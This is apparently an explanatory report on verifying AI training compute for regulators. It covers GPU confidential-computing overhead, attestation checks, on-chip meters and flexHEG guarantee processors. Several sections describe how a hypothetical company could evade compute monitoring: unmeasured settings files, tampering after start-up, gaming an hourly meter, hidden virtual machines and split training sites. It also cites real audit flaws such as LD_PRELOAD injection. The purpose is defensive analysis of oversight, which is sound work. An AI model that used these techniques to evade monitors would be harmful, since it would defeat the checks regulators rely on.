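Larkfield trained its model on thousands of GPUs, but confidential computing has only recently supported more than one at a time. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s in their server but could assign only one to a confidential virtual machine. Later Nvidia software added a mode called Protected PCIe, which can assign several to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for speed, not traffic over NVLink, the direct links between GPUs. In their proposed format, Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs share no confidential data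 over such links. This rules out ordinary training of large models, in which GPUs exchange results at every step.

Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how confidential computing affects speed on a single Intel server with eight B200s. They ran each workload twice on the same machine and disks, once with confidential computing on and once with it off. They assumed the system was secure and did not test its security.

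| Workload | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, software adapted | Under 1% of output |
| Running a model on four GPUs, software adapted | About 1.5% of output |
| Running a model on eight GPUs, software adapted | About 3% of output |
| Running a model on one GPU, software as shipped | 34–39% of output |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% more time |
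| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

The GPUs do arithmetic at almost the same speed in both modes, so nearly all the slowdown comes from communication. Each command from the processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and some copies that would normally run in the background delay the next step. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling commands and moving the copying to a separate worker, which is why the results for running a model differ so much.

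Encrypting NVLink reduces its capacity by roughly 10 to 18%, and better software can't recover the lost capacity. The loss affects training most. One model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds per training step with encryption and 13.95 without it. With encryption on, the 8-bit format, which companies use to save time, was slower than the 16-bit format.

With the same slowdown, Larkfield's 30-day run would take 33 or 34 days. That is a substantial cost for a company with 8,000 chips, and a regulator could not reasonably call it negligible. Larkfield could not get even this result with its present H100s, because they don't encrypt NVLink.

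The real overhead for a large cluster is probably higher. At eight chips per server, Larkfield has 1,000 servers, and a training run has to pass data between them. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential computing blocks direct transfers between a network card and a GPU's memory, so the data must go through the processors of both servers. They did not measure the overhead of this detour, or how long attestation and starting a confidential virtual machine take. They also found that confidential mode disables Nvidia's tool for profiling GPU work, to prevent leaks, so a verifier loses one possible source of readings.

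The attestations are easier to scale than the training, because the regulator can check each server separately. One round for all of Larkfield would take 1,000 requests.

### Who does the checking

The regulator can check the GPU with Nvidia's service or with its own verifier. Nvidia's service is easier to use because it needs little expertise and Nvidia updates it for new chips and firmware. But the regulator must then trust Nvidia to run the service honestly and correctly, as well as trusting it as the maker of the chip and its keys. Spina and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of trust and ask operators to disclose which kind each piece of evidence requires.

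A checking service can also make mistakes. While testing Intel's service, CENSUS found a bug and reported it to Intel. CENSUS advises clients to compare the service's result with the original evidence, because otherwise they rely on the service instead of the hardware.

A local verifier reduces a regulator's dependence on Nvidia but does not end it. Intel offers one for GPU evidence, but it still gets reference values and revocation status from Nvidia. The regulator could safely store the reference values because Nvidia signs them, but a stored revocation status soon goes out of date. A European regulator may accept this dependence, but a government that regards Nvidia as an arm of a rival state would have a stronger objection that a local verifier would not remove.

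For a compute report, the best arrangement is for Larkfield to give the regulator the signed evidence and for the regulator to check it with its own software. The regulator can then keep the evidence and re-examine it if someone later discovers a flaw in the firmware or the verifier, which it couldn't do if it had kept only a "pass" result.

Whoever relies on an attestation result should also read more than the overall verdict. In the sample result that Kostal and colleagues provide, the verdict is favourable even though the processor's firmware is out of date and two GPU components had no reference values to match. The sample doesn't describe a real machine, but it shows that a rule for an overall pass can be lenient enough to allow such problems.

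### How often to check

Spina and colleagues criticise the usual practice of checking a machine only when it starts. They recommend checking the software that runs in the virtual machine every 60 seconds by default, because an attacker could alter it at any time. Checking all of Larkfield's GPUs at that rate would require about 17 requests a second and produce about 11.5 million chip reports a day.

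Most minute-by-minute attestation reports would add little, because a GPU's firmware hashes normally stay the same until it restarts or someone updates it. The reports would mainly confirm that the same chip was still responding. The regulator would do better to require an attestation at the start of a training run and after every restart or change of hardware, with unannounced checks in between. If Larkfield knew when the checks were coming, it could load the approved firmware just before each one, much as Volkswagen's cars turned on their emission controls for the test.

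The regulator must also decide how long a result remains valid. Intel's sample result expires after five minutes, and the one from Kostal and colleagues after eight hours. A short period suits a service that is about to send secrets to a machine. But a compute report covers weeks of past work, so the regulator needs a series of dated results, and the gaps between results matter more than how soon each one expires.

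### When no answer comes

If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error and issues no result. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, and the client then has to start again. A verifier can treat a missing result as a failure (*failing closed*) or accept the machine anyway (*failing open*).

Failing open is dangerous because the reporter can interrupt communication. If Nvidia had revoked a chip's certificate, Larkfield could get the chip accepted by blocking the revocation query. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this, since it protects data from the machine's owner but doesn't stop the owner from disconnecting the machine. Spina and colleagues therefore fail closed, withdrawing trust from any machine that sends no report for twice the normal interval.

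Their rule suits a company deciding whether to send secrets to a machine, where a false alarm usually causes only a delay. A regulator that treated every missing response as a violation would blame Larkfield for Nvidia's outages. It should wait to accept the report until the check succeeds, and accuse Larkfield of a violation only after a deadline has passed. If the regulator contacts Nvidia directly, it will know when Nvidia's service was down, so Larkfield can't blame an outage for its own failure to send evidence from its servers.

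### Reading a failure

Intel gives an example of a server in which one GPU passes attestation and another fails. The failing GPU has valid certificates, a valid signature and the right nonce, but its driver and VBIOS don't match the versions in the reference files. It is evidently a genuine chip with the wrong software. Intel suggests that the verifier look at the details and decide whether the GPU is still fit for use.

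Spina and colleagues are stricter and reject the whole machine if any GPU fails. This is sensible before sending secrets to a server, but in a large cluster it can disqualify many GPUs that passed. If one GPU in a thousand failed for a harmless reason, Larkfield would have eight failures, which could disqualify 64 chips.

Checks are likely to fail for innocent reasons because the software is fragile. CENSUS installed a newer Nvidia driver than the deployment guide specified, and the virtual machine crashed. An operator might therefore have a good reason to keep an old driver that the regulator no longer accepts. The regulator should repeat a failed check and ask for an explanation before drawing any conclusion about the company.

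| Step | What a failure looks like | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Request the evidence | No reply, or a reply after the nonce has expired | Restart, repair or network fault; confidential mode switched off |
| Check the certificate chain | An invalid signature, or a chain that doesn't reach the verifier's copy of the root | Incomplete chain from the driver; verifier's copy of the root out of date |
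| Check for revocation | A revoked certificate, or no answer | Vendor's service down; certificate withdrawn because of a flaw in a whole group of chips |
| Check the nonce | A different number in the report | Delayed reply to an earlier request |
| Check the report's signature | A signature that doesn't match the attestation certificate | Data damaged on the way; firmware update after the verifier collected the certificate |
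| Fetch the reference values | No file for that version, or an invalid signature on the file | Very new software; vendor's service down; expired certificate on the file |
| Compare the records | One or more hashes that differ from the permitted values | Unfinished update; driver and VBIOS from different releases |
| Check versions and settings | A version below the minimum, or debugging switched on | Update postponed because it caused crashes; machine left in test mode after a repair |
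| Check the processor's evidence | Unknown software in the virtual machine, or out-of-date processor firmware | Routine system update; cloud company slow to install a patch |
| Check the binding | "False", "unknown" or no entry | Checking service that doesn't test for binding; GPU replaced without a new attestation |

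## What a valid attestation leaves unproved

Suppose Larkfield's servers pass every check, and nobody has stolen a signing key or tampered with a chip. The regulator then knows only that a device holding a certified key reported certain software after receiving the nonce. The regulator has asked Larkfield to run a metering program in a confidential virtual machine on every server. The program adds up the hours each GPU works, and the regulator hopes to accept its total whenever the server passes. That total could still be wrong in several ways that would not invalidate a signature.

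### Settings outside the fingerprint

On AMD's server processors, a separate security processor fingerprints a confidential virtual machine while loading it. It hashes the machine's memory block by block, and each hash also covers the block's address and the previous hash. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, list what the fingerprint typically covers: the start-up firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), a small initial file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's initial state. The fingerprint does not cover anything the machine loads later, such as files on a disk or code from the network.

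Suppose the metering program reads a settings file from the disk, and the file sets the minimum length of a counted job to 0 minutes. If Larkfield changes the 0 to 600, the program ignores every job under ten hours. Larkfield can then split its training into nine-hour jobs and report almost no work. The fingerprint stays the same because it doesn't cover the settings file.

Auditors found gaps of this kind in the system behind WhatsApp's AI features, such as message summaries. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, runs these features in confidential virtual machines so that its own staff cannot read the messages. A user's phone checks Meta's attestation before it sends anything, so it is in the same position as the regulator checking Larkfield's. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch, and six consultants with full access to the source code spent February 2025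 on it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

Two of the eight concerned data that the fingerprint did not cover. At start-up, each virtual machine read a disk image supplied by its host server. One file on this disk set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load extra code before its own. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have put malicious code on the same disk, disguised as a data file, and used LD_PRELOAD to run it with full administrator rights. The attestation would still have passed.

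The other finding concerned the tables that describe a server's hardware to the operating system. The host supplies these tables too, and they can contain small programs. The auditors created a table for a fake device and confirmed that it wrote a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory during start-up without changing the fingerprint.

Meta fixed both problems. It now accepts only a set list of environment variables, with values of at most 50 characters and almost no punctuation. It also adopted new start-up software that compares the hardware tables with an expected hash, which the fingerprint covers. By the end of the review, Meta had fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues, including six of the eight severe ones, and partly fixed four others.

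One issue it left open is minor for WhatsApp but would matter more to a regulator. Meta hashed the contents of certain folders without the file names. One folder held two files of instructions, one for summarising long conversations and one for short ones. An insider could have renamed the files so that the model applied the "short" instructions to long conversations, without changing the folder's hash. Meta replied that such folders cannot introduce unapproved code. But a regulator would also care about data, such as the ten-hour limit in Larkfield's settings file and the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers that training produces.

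Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to measure every input or treat it as hostile. Gloria Z thinks incomplete measurement may be the most likely way for such systems to fail, because an adversary can exploit it without breaking any cryptography. The WhatsApp audit supports that view, although it covers only one system. A regulator without the source code would have had much more trouble finding the same gaps.

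The obvious remedy is to measure more. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes measurements that now form a chain. The processor's fingerprint covers the small initial file system, which contains the expected hash of the main file system. Software in the main file system then checks each application, model and set of instructions before loading it, and adds the results to the evidence. The phone can therefore check components that the processor did not hash.

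Some settings have to differ between servers, so a single approved fingerprint can't include them, and the software has to restrict their values instead. A model's weights are also hard to include, because they can exceed 100 gigabytes and Spina and colleagues consider hashing them at start-up too slow. They suggest encrypting the weights so that decryption fails if anyone has altered them.

### An hour after start-up

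Suppose one of Larkfield's servers starts at 9:00 with the approved software. At 9:40 an administrator exploits a flaw in the kernel and replaces the metering program in memory. At 10:00 the regulator sends a new nonce, and the AMD processor signs a new report with the same fingerprint as before. The processor calculated the fingerprint when the machine started and copies it into every later report, so a fresh nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurement may be much older.

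An attacker does not always need to alter the kernel. *PS-UIE* (2026), a proposal for controlling which programs a confidential virtual machine may run, points out that the machine can load kernel modules, start services and bring in new executable code after the start-up check. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) adds that cloud customers often get assurances about the platform and the start-up state but can see little of the code that runs. Gloria Z notes that the approved program might also be present in the machine without ever starting. She describes the company Tinfoil's remedy, a measured start-up program that runs first, enforces the approved configuration, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the outcome to the signed report.

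To detect later changes, something inside the machine has to keep measuring. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) does this. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that IMA hashes files as the machine uses them, according to a chosen policy, and records the hashes in a log. It also adds each entry to a protected register that software can extend but not rewrite. If Larkfield started an unapproved program at 9:40, its hash would enter the log, and if someone deleted the entry, the log would no longer match the register.

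This might not catch the administrator who changed the metering program in memory, because that attack need not involve a new file. Spina and colleagues would therefore add regular checks of the kernel's tables and of the programs' behaviour, such as the network connections they open. They acknowledge that their basic kernel checks miss some ways of redirecting the kernel's functions, and that an attacker who stays within the expected behaviour may go undetected. File hashes may also miss code that AI software runs, because much of that software is written in Python, which can load or generate code while running.

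Repeated checks therefore help only if they include new measurements, and even then they detect only the changes that the measuring software looks for. Restarting the machine also helps, because it discards changes that exist only in memory. Meta regularly restarts its confidential virtual machines. Larkfield could do the same, but each restart would interrupt its training run.

### Approved code that breaks the rule

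Now suppose that the metering program is complete, unaltered and running. It was written to check each GPU every hour on the hour, and to count the whole hour as idle if the GPU is idle at that moment. Larkfield notices this and pauses its training for one minute at the top of every hour. The program then records the GPUs as idle for the whole month, even though every fingerprint matches the reference value.

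Asad and colleagues describe a software measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the approved software contains a back door, the processor will still measure the software accurately and sign the result. This limit of attestation is well understood, and Imamura traces it to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. Auditors should therefore check the software for ways the reporter could make it produce false results, as well as for errors.

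A smaller program is easier to review. Meta has cut its basic image down to the Linux kernel, the software that produces attestations, a controlled channel for network traffic and some tools for collecting performance figures. Gloria Z recommends leaving out anything that can alter the machine, such as remote login or software installers, which also makes the machine harder to change after start-up. But the Linux kernel is a large program, and she concedes that AI systems need it to run the GPU's driver. Larkfield's training software would add much more code, which its engineers might change every week.

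### From source code to fingerprint

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a *binary*, the machine instructions that a computer runs. People review the source code, so the regulator could approve Larkfield's source code and then receive a fingerprint for a binary compiled from different code.

Hess and colleagues describe how this could have happened at Meta. An engineer compiled the start-up firmware by hand and stored the result in an internal folder. The firmware had to check the 32-byte hashes of the kernel and the initial file system before loading them. A dishonest engineer with access to the folder could have substituted firmware that compared only the first four bytes of each hash. Four bytes have 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a computer could generate variants of a malicious file until one matched. Matching all 32 bytes this way would be infeasible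 because they have 2^256 possible values.

The altered firmware would have had a different fingerprint, but Meta would probably have approved it as part of a routine update. It would have behaved normally in tests. The auditors judged that nobody, including Meta's other security engineers, was likely to discover such a change. Meta has since automated its builds and now records the source or expected hash of every binary included in them.

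With a *reproducible build*, the regulator could check this itself by compiling the reviewed source code with the same tools and settings, which would produce the same binary and therefore the same fingerprint. This is difficult because builds often include details of the machine that runs them. Gloria Z notes that most software is not fully reproducible, and that developers often rely on a trusted build service to certify which source code it used. Meta's images were still not fully reproducible at the end of the audit, so outsiders could not rely on the source code alone.

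Larkfield may also refuse to show the regulator its source code, which is a trade secret. Imamura proposes a way around this that uses two programs, a builder and an auditor, each running in a TEE:

1. The builder compiles Larkfield's secret source code and signs a statement that source code with the hash 3a9d produces a binary with the fingerprint 51f0.
2. The auditor runs agreed tests on the same source code and signs a statement that code with the hash 3a9d gave these results.
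3. Larkfield's server attests that it is running software with the fingerprint 51f0.

The regulator can use the matching hashes to link the three statements without seeing the code. The regulator must be able to inspect the builder and the auditor, or it would be trusting whoever supplied them. A compromised compiler inside the builder could still insert a back door into a binary made from clean source code.

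Imamura's prototype of the auditor runs Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security flaws. Such a scan would not reveal that the metering program checks the GPUs only on the hour. Larkfield could also run many audits and submit only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises the party relying on the results to specify the tests in advance.

### Public logs of releases

Larkfield might run the approved program on most servers and a special version on a few. A public log makes this harder to hide. Meta sends the hash of each release to a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and WhatsApp does not connect to a machine whose software lacks a signed log entry. If Larkfield's regulator imposed the same rule, any special version that passed the check would have a permanent entry in the log.

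The Trusted Computing Group points out that a record of software does not mean anyone has examined it. Meta's altered firmware would have appeared in the log like any other release. Meta gives eligible researchers access to its binaries, sometimes after a delay of up to 90 days for security fixes. It keeps its models and their instructions private, so outsiders can see that something in them changed but not what.

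The log also requires some trust. Some logs have a mathematical structure that lets outsiders detect deleted or altered entries. Meta's white paper describes Cloudflare's as "a simple log maintained by a third party", so users depend on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Hess and colleagues listed this dependence as an unresolved issue. Meta argues that two separate companies would have to collude to defeat the system. That may reassure WhatsApp's users, but it would be less convincing to a government that suspects another government of directing both companies.

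Meta retires old releases by making their log entries expire, after a few weeks for the basic image and after months for models. It also issues a signed list of withdrawn releases every three hours. Each signature is valid for 24 hours, so a dishonest host could hold back newer lists and keep using a withdrawn release for up to a day, which is short compared with a 30-day training run.

### A second virtual machine

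Even a perfect metering program counts only the work done in its own virtual machine. Larkfield could assign four of a server's eight GPUs to the approved virtual machine and the other four to a second one without a metering program. The approved machine would pass attestation and correctly count the hours of its own four GPUs. Its report would omit the second machine, because the isolation that protects the metering program from Larkfield also blocks the program's access to Larkfield's other work.

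Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting one virtual machine and monitoring the whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan". Diverting even a small share of the GPUs could matter. She roughly estimates that 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre could pass a proposed treaty threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days.

Larkfield could also use the same GPUs for both purposes at different times. Asad and colleagues explain that the *hypervisor*, the host software that creates and schedules virtual machines, can pause or stop a confidential virtual machine at any time. Larkfield could run the approved virtual machine from 8:00 to 20:00 and give the GPUs to another one overnight. The metering program would correctly report 12 hours of work a day, although the GPUs had worked for 24.

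The regulator could detect some of this hidden use by requiring all eight GPUs in a server to respond in the same short round, each with its own certified identity and bound to an approved virtual machine. If four of them were assigned to a second virtual machine, their responses would be missing. Unannounced rounds at night would expose a switch to another virtual machine, or at least force Larkfield to explain why the approved one was off. But Larkfield could still switch between rounds, and the regulator can check only the GPUs it knows about.

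### Which claims an attestation supports

The table assumes that the keys and hardware are sound and that the verifier has checked the certificates, the signatures, the nonce and the binding between the processor and the GPUs.

| Claim | Status | Conditions, or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | Proved | None beyond the assumptions above |
| The chip started with approved firmware | Proved under conditions | The verifier trusts the vendor's reference values and sets minimum versions |
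| The server started the approved workload | Proved under conditions | The measurements cover all code and settings that affect the workload, and the verifier can trace the binary to reviewed source code |
| The approved workload is still running unaltered | Proved under conditions | Trustworthy software inside the machine keeps measuring it and can detect the relevant kinds of change |
| The workload follows the rule | Not proved | Review and testing of the code |
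| The reported amount of compute is correct | Not proved | Trustworthy readings of the work done |
| The chip is at the declared location | Not proved | Separate evidence of location |
| There is no hidden work | Not proved | Evidence about other virtual machines, the time between checks and undeclared chips |

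## From attested chips to a compute total

The European threshold applies to the number of operations behind a model, and no attestation contains that number. The verifier has to calculate it:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the average share of that speed it achieved. A data centre with 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as an H100, would do 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP in thirty days (2,592,000 seconds) if the chips ran at peak speed throughout. At 40% utilisation the total is about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold of 10^25, but at 35% it is about 9.1 × 10^24, which is under the threshold.

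Attestation helps with two of the four factors. It shows how many certified chips responded and the chip model, which determines peak speed. Even if all 10,000 chips were attested, an unverified difference of five percentage points in utilisation would still determine whether the AI model is above or below the threshold.

Without a utilisation reading, the attested chips establish only an upper limit of 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP for the month. That limit is sometimes enough, because fewer than 3,858 such chips cannot reach 10^25 FLOP in 30 days even at peak speed. A regulator could therefore accept a claim to be under the threshold from an operator with a smaller fleet without knowing how heavily the chips were used.

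Operators replace chips that break down during a run, so the verifier should apply the formula to each chip for the hours it was in use and add up the results.

### Where the utilisation figure comes from

Engineers usually calculate utilisation instead of measuring it. They work out from the model's design how many operations its training requires, then divide by the number the chips could have done in the same time. The result depends on getting the design right. Engineers at Nvidia compared such figures with the chips' own counters for 608 training jobs on H100s. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that average utilisation was almost the same by both methods, at 25.1% and 25.0%, but that the two figures for individual jobs differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and by more than ten points for about a fifth of them.

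For one job on 288 GPUs, the training software reported 54% utilisation while the counters showed 26%. The software had assumed that part of the model was larger than it was, which roughly tripled the operation count. The corrected software figure was 18%. This error was unintentional and made the total too high, but an undercount would make a model appear to be under a threshold it had crossed.

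Larkfield's reported 40% would have to be about 49% for its model to reach the European threshold. That nine-point gap is within the range of honest mistakes Pedersen and colleagues found, although jobs on 768 or more GPUs agreed to within five points. A regulator therefore has reason to want a reading from the chip itself, even when it trusts the company. The reading could come from counters already in the chip, small meters spread across a new chip, or a separate processor that monitors the chip.

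### Existing performance counters

Nearly all the arithmetic in AI training consists of multiplying matrices, which modern GPUs do in special circuits called tensor cores. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilisation from two existing readings, the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are busy and the speed of the chip's clock:

utilisation ≈ share of cycles with tensor cores busy × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

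Clock speed matters because a chip lowers it to limit heat and power use. In one sustained test, an H100's clock averaged 1,352 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz for the tensor cores. Even if those cores had been busy in every cycle, the chip would have reached only 74% of its peak speed.

In controlled tests, the estimate was usually within one to three percentage points of the true figure. It tended to be too high, because the chip pads matrices to fit blocks of a fixed size and the counter includes the padding. The estimate would normally be accurate enough to distinguish 35% from 40%, provided nobody had altered the readings.

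Each counter covers a single chip, so adding up the readings from all the chips counts every operation once, as long as the time periods do not overlap. But the tensor-core counter averages over 30 seconds at most, so a complete record of a 30-day run would need 86,400 readings from each chip, or 864 million from the whole fleet.

The H100 does not sign these readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that anyone with administrator rights on the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that the chip keeps no sealed log. Gu and colleagues explain that this is easy outside confidential mode because the server's administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. When they scanned about four million register positions on an H100 in confidential mode, 99.78%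 returned zero.

Confidential mode thus prevents the owner from accessing the registers, but it also switches off some detailed readings to prevent leaks. Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attack, which used counters to extract information from confidential virtual machines. A monthly total would reveal much less than a reading every 30 seconds, so a governance meter could keep the detailed record inside the chip and release only the total.

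*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip could sign the compute total. The chip would share a new public key before the measurements began, then sign the readings that a protected program collected. Nvidia already uses unsigned readings of this kind across large fleets to find wasted capacity. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest of the three approaches and the weakest against a hostile owner.

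### Small meters across the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each new chip. The main purpose is to stop people from using stolen or smuggled chips, but the design also meters their use. Each block controls a small, essential piece of the chip's logic, such as a switch that routes data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it refuses to work.
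2. The block generates a nonce, which the owner sends to an authority such as a regulator.
3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits.
4. The block adds the licensed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it performs.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops and the chip no longer calculates correctly.

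In the main design, the blocks hold no secret key that an attacker with a microscope could steal, but this also means that a block cannot sign a count. The regulator would have to infer the total from the licences it had issued. That gives an upper limit, since the owner may not use the whole allowance and loses what remains whenever the chip powers off. The regulator would also need a rate for converting data-switch operations into FLOPs.

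Each licence is valid for only one nonce, so the owner can't use it twice. The regulator must also avoid adding together the allowances of all the blocks on a chip. The blocks take part in the same work, so the sum would count that work thousands of times.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Issuing the licences would be a bigger task. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block each day, which comes to 20 million licences a day for a fleet of 10,000 chips.

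As of April 2026, the blocks existed only as a design. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

### A separate guarantee processor

Counters and security blocks can show how much work a chip did, but not which model the work was for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who claims to spend 80% of its computing on running models and 20% on training, when the whole data centre is training one model. A developer could also describe one long training run as several unrelated runs.

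The *flexHEG* proposal adds a second, simpler processor to each AI chip. This *guarantee processor* sits on the path that data takes into and out of the chip, inside an enclosure that reveals whether anyone has tampered with it. A stronger enclosure would permanently disable the chip if tampered with. The guarantee processor's design would be public, so experts from rival countries could inspect it without seeing the AI chip's design.

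The guarantee processor keeps a log of the work behind each result. Chips constantly exchange results during training, so it has to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, even though the two chips did only 3,000 operations between them.

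Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip. Chip A sends its result with the entry "A: 2,000". Chip B adds "B: 1,000" and returns both entries. Chip A compares them with its own log, keeps the higher figure for each chip, and adds these figures to get 3,000. Such a log would take only about 30 megabytes for a million chips. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor signs a certificate containing the log. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the same idea as a trail of receipts that leads back to the random numbers that training started from.

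A company could try to hide the compute already used on a model by exporting it half-trained and bringing it back as ordinary data. The guarantee processor would therefore record a hash of all outside data, and an auditor would have to confirm where the data came from. A waiting period could serve the same purpose. If each run could use at most 10^26 FLOP and outside data could be used only after three months, a company would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP through successive runs.

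The log still depends on an accurate count from each chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking it from the performance counters or the instructions sent to the chip, or estimating it from power use. A false count would go into the signed log unchanged. The log also omits work whose results never reach another chip, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

Petrie and Aarne report only one part as built, a prototype that measures power use in fine detail. Secure enclosures are already sold for small cryptographic processors, but AI chips give off far more heat. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor reduces performance. Petrie and Aarne hoped for deployment by 2027, but they roughly estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would replace other chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a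 manufacturer starts work. Adding the processor to existing chips, perhaps by replacing their network card, would be faster, but an attacker could detach it more easily.

### How much a hidden one per cent can do

Gloria Z describes completeness as an upper bound on the computing that the declarations leave out. The same formula gives that bound. In the fleet of 10,000 chips, a hidden 1% is 100 chips, which perform 10^17 FLOP per second at peak speed. They would reach the proposed treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, a little longer than her rough estimate. At 40% utilisation they would take 289 days.

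The hidden 1% could be spread across all 10,000 chips, with each doing undeclared work for about 14 minutes a day. A utilisation figure that was one percentage point too low would also conceal as much work as 100 chips do at peak speed. An error of one to three points is a good result for a performance counter, but it could conceal the work of 100 to 300 such chips.

To find how large a gap it can tolerate, a verifier can turn the formula around:

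hidden chips needed = threshold ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time)

Over a year at 40% utilisation, about 790 hidden chips could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 79 would be enough to reach the treaty limit of 10^24. A check that accounts for 95% of the fleet would therefore be useless for the treaty limit, but adequate for the European rule if the missing chips were used without any of the others.

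### Chips and sites outside the count

A chip that its owner never enrolled sends no readings, so the verifier needs an independent count of the owner's chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a census based on chip makers' records and any government registries. They expect it to cover most data-centre chips easily, because a few multinational companies own the great majority. They doubt that the census could ever be perfect or prove that no government had a secret data centre.

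They would probably exempt gaming GPUs, although the best ones are nearly as powerful as data-centre chips. They reason that intelligence agencies and inspectors would probably notice anyone who collected enough of them to matter. This argument is more convincing for a limit of 10^25 FLOP than for 10^24, which takes a tenth as many chips.

The owner of older chips may declare them honestly and still have no way to attest them. Nvidia introduced its trusted execution environment for GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The previous generation's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so about 320 A100s could do the work of the 100 hidden chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that frontier companies tend to abandon an old generation within about four years of the next one's launch. But an A100 that is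 too slow for a frontier model can still contribute to a smaller forbidden one. Unless the verifier has other evidence, it should count chips that can't be attested as running at peak speed for the whole period.

Splitting a training run between sites can keep each site's total below a compute threshold, even if every chip reports accurately. If the 10,000 chips were split equally between two data centres, each would report 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, below the 10^25 threshold. To know that the two figures should be added, the verifier must know that both sites worked on the same model. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could link supposedly separate clusters by passing only averaged model updates between them. The sites no longer need fast links to do this. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents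 at ordinary internet speeds.

FlexHEG's logs would connect the two sites if the data travelled through guarantee processors at both ends. Per-chip counters and caps on each chip's operations would not connect them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours such caps, lists task splitting as a remaining risk.

### Stating the total as a range

A bare total such as 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP depends on several assumptions, and some of them matter more than the five-point difference in utilisation. The verifier should ask for each one in writing. For the fleet of 10,000 chips, the effects are as follows:

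| Assumption | Total over 30 days |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation, no idle days | 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8-bit numbers throughout | 2.07 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8-bit numbers in half of the busy cycles | 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP |
| True utilisation two points lower, because of padding | 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Three idle days left out of the average utilisation | 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The number format has such a large effect because the tensor-core counter records busy cycles regardless of how many bits each number has. An H100 does twice as many operations per cycle with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same reading can represent twice as many operations. If a run mixes formats, the verifier needs to know the share of cycles spent on each.

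A verifier can mistakenly double the total by using a peak speed that assumes *sparsity*. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and vendors often advertise a peak speed that counts the skipped operations. For ordinary training, the verifier should use the lower "dense" speed.

Idle time causes errors when average utilisation and the time it is multiplied by cover different periods. If engineers average utilisation over the 27 days when the chips were training, they must multiply it by 27 days, not 30. The rule should also state whether to count work that the chips repeated after a crash, because a counter includes it and a calculation from the model's design usually doesn't.

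Vendors do not always publish error margins for their readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia gives a 5% margin for power readings on two old GPU generations but none for the A100's total-energy counter. A verifier may have to run a known workload to determine the margin.

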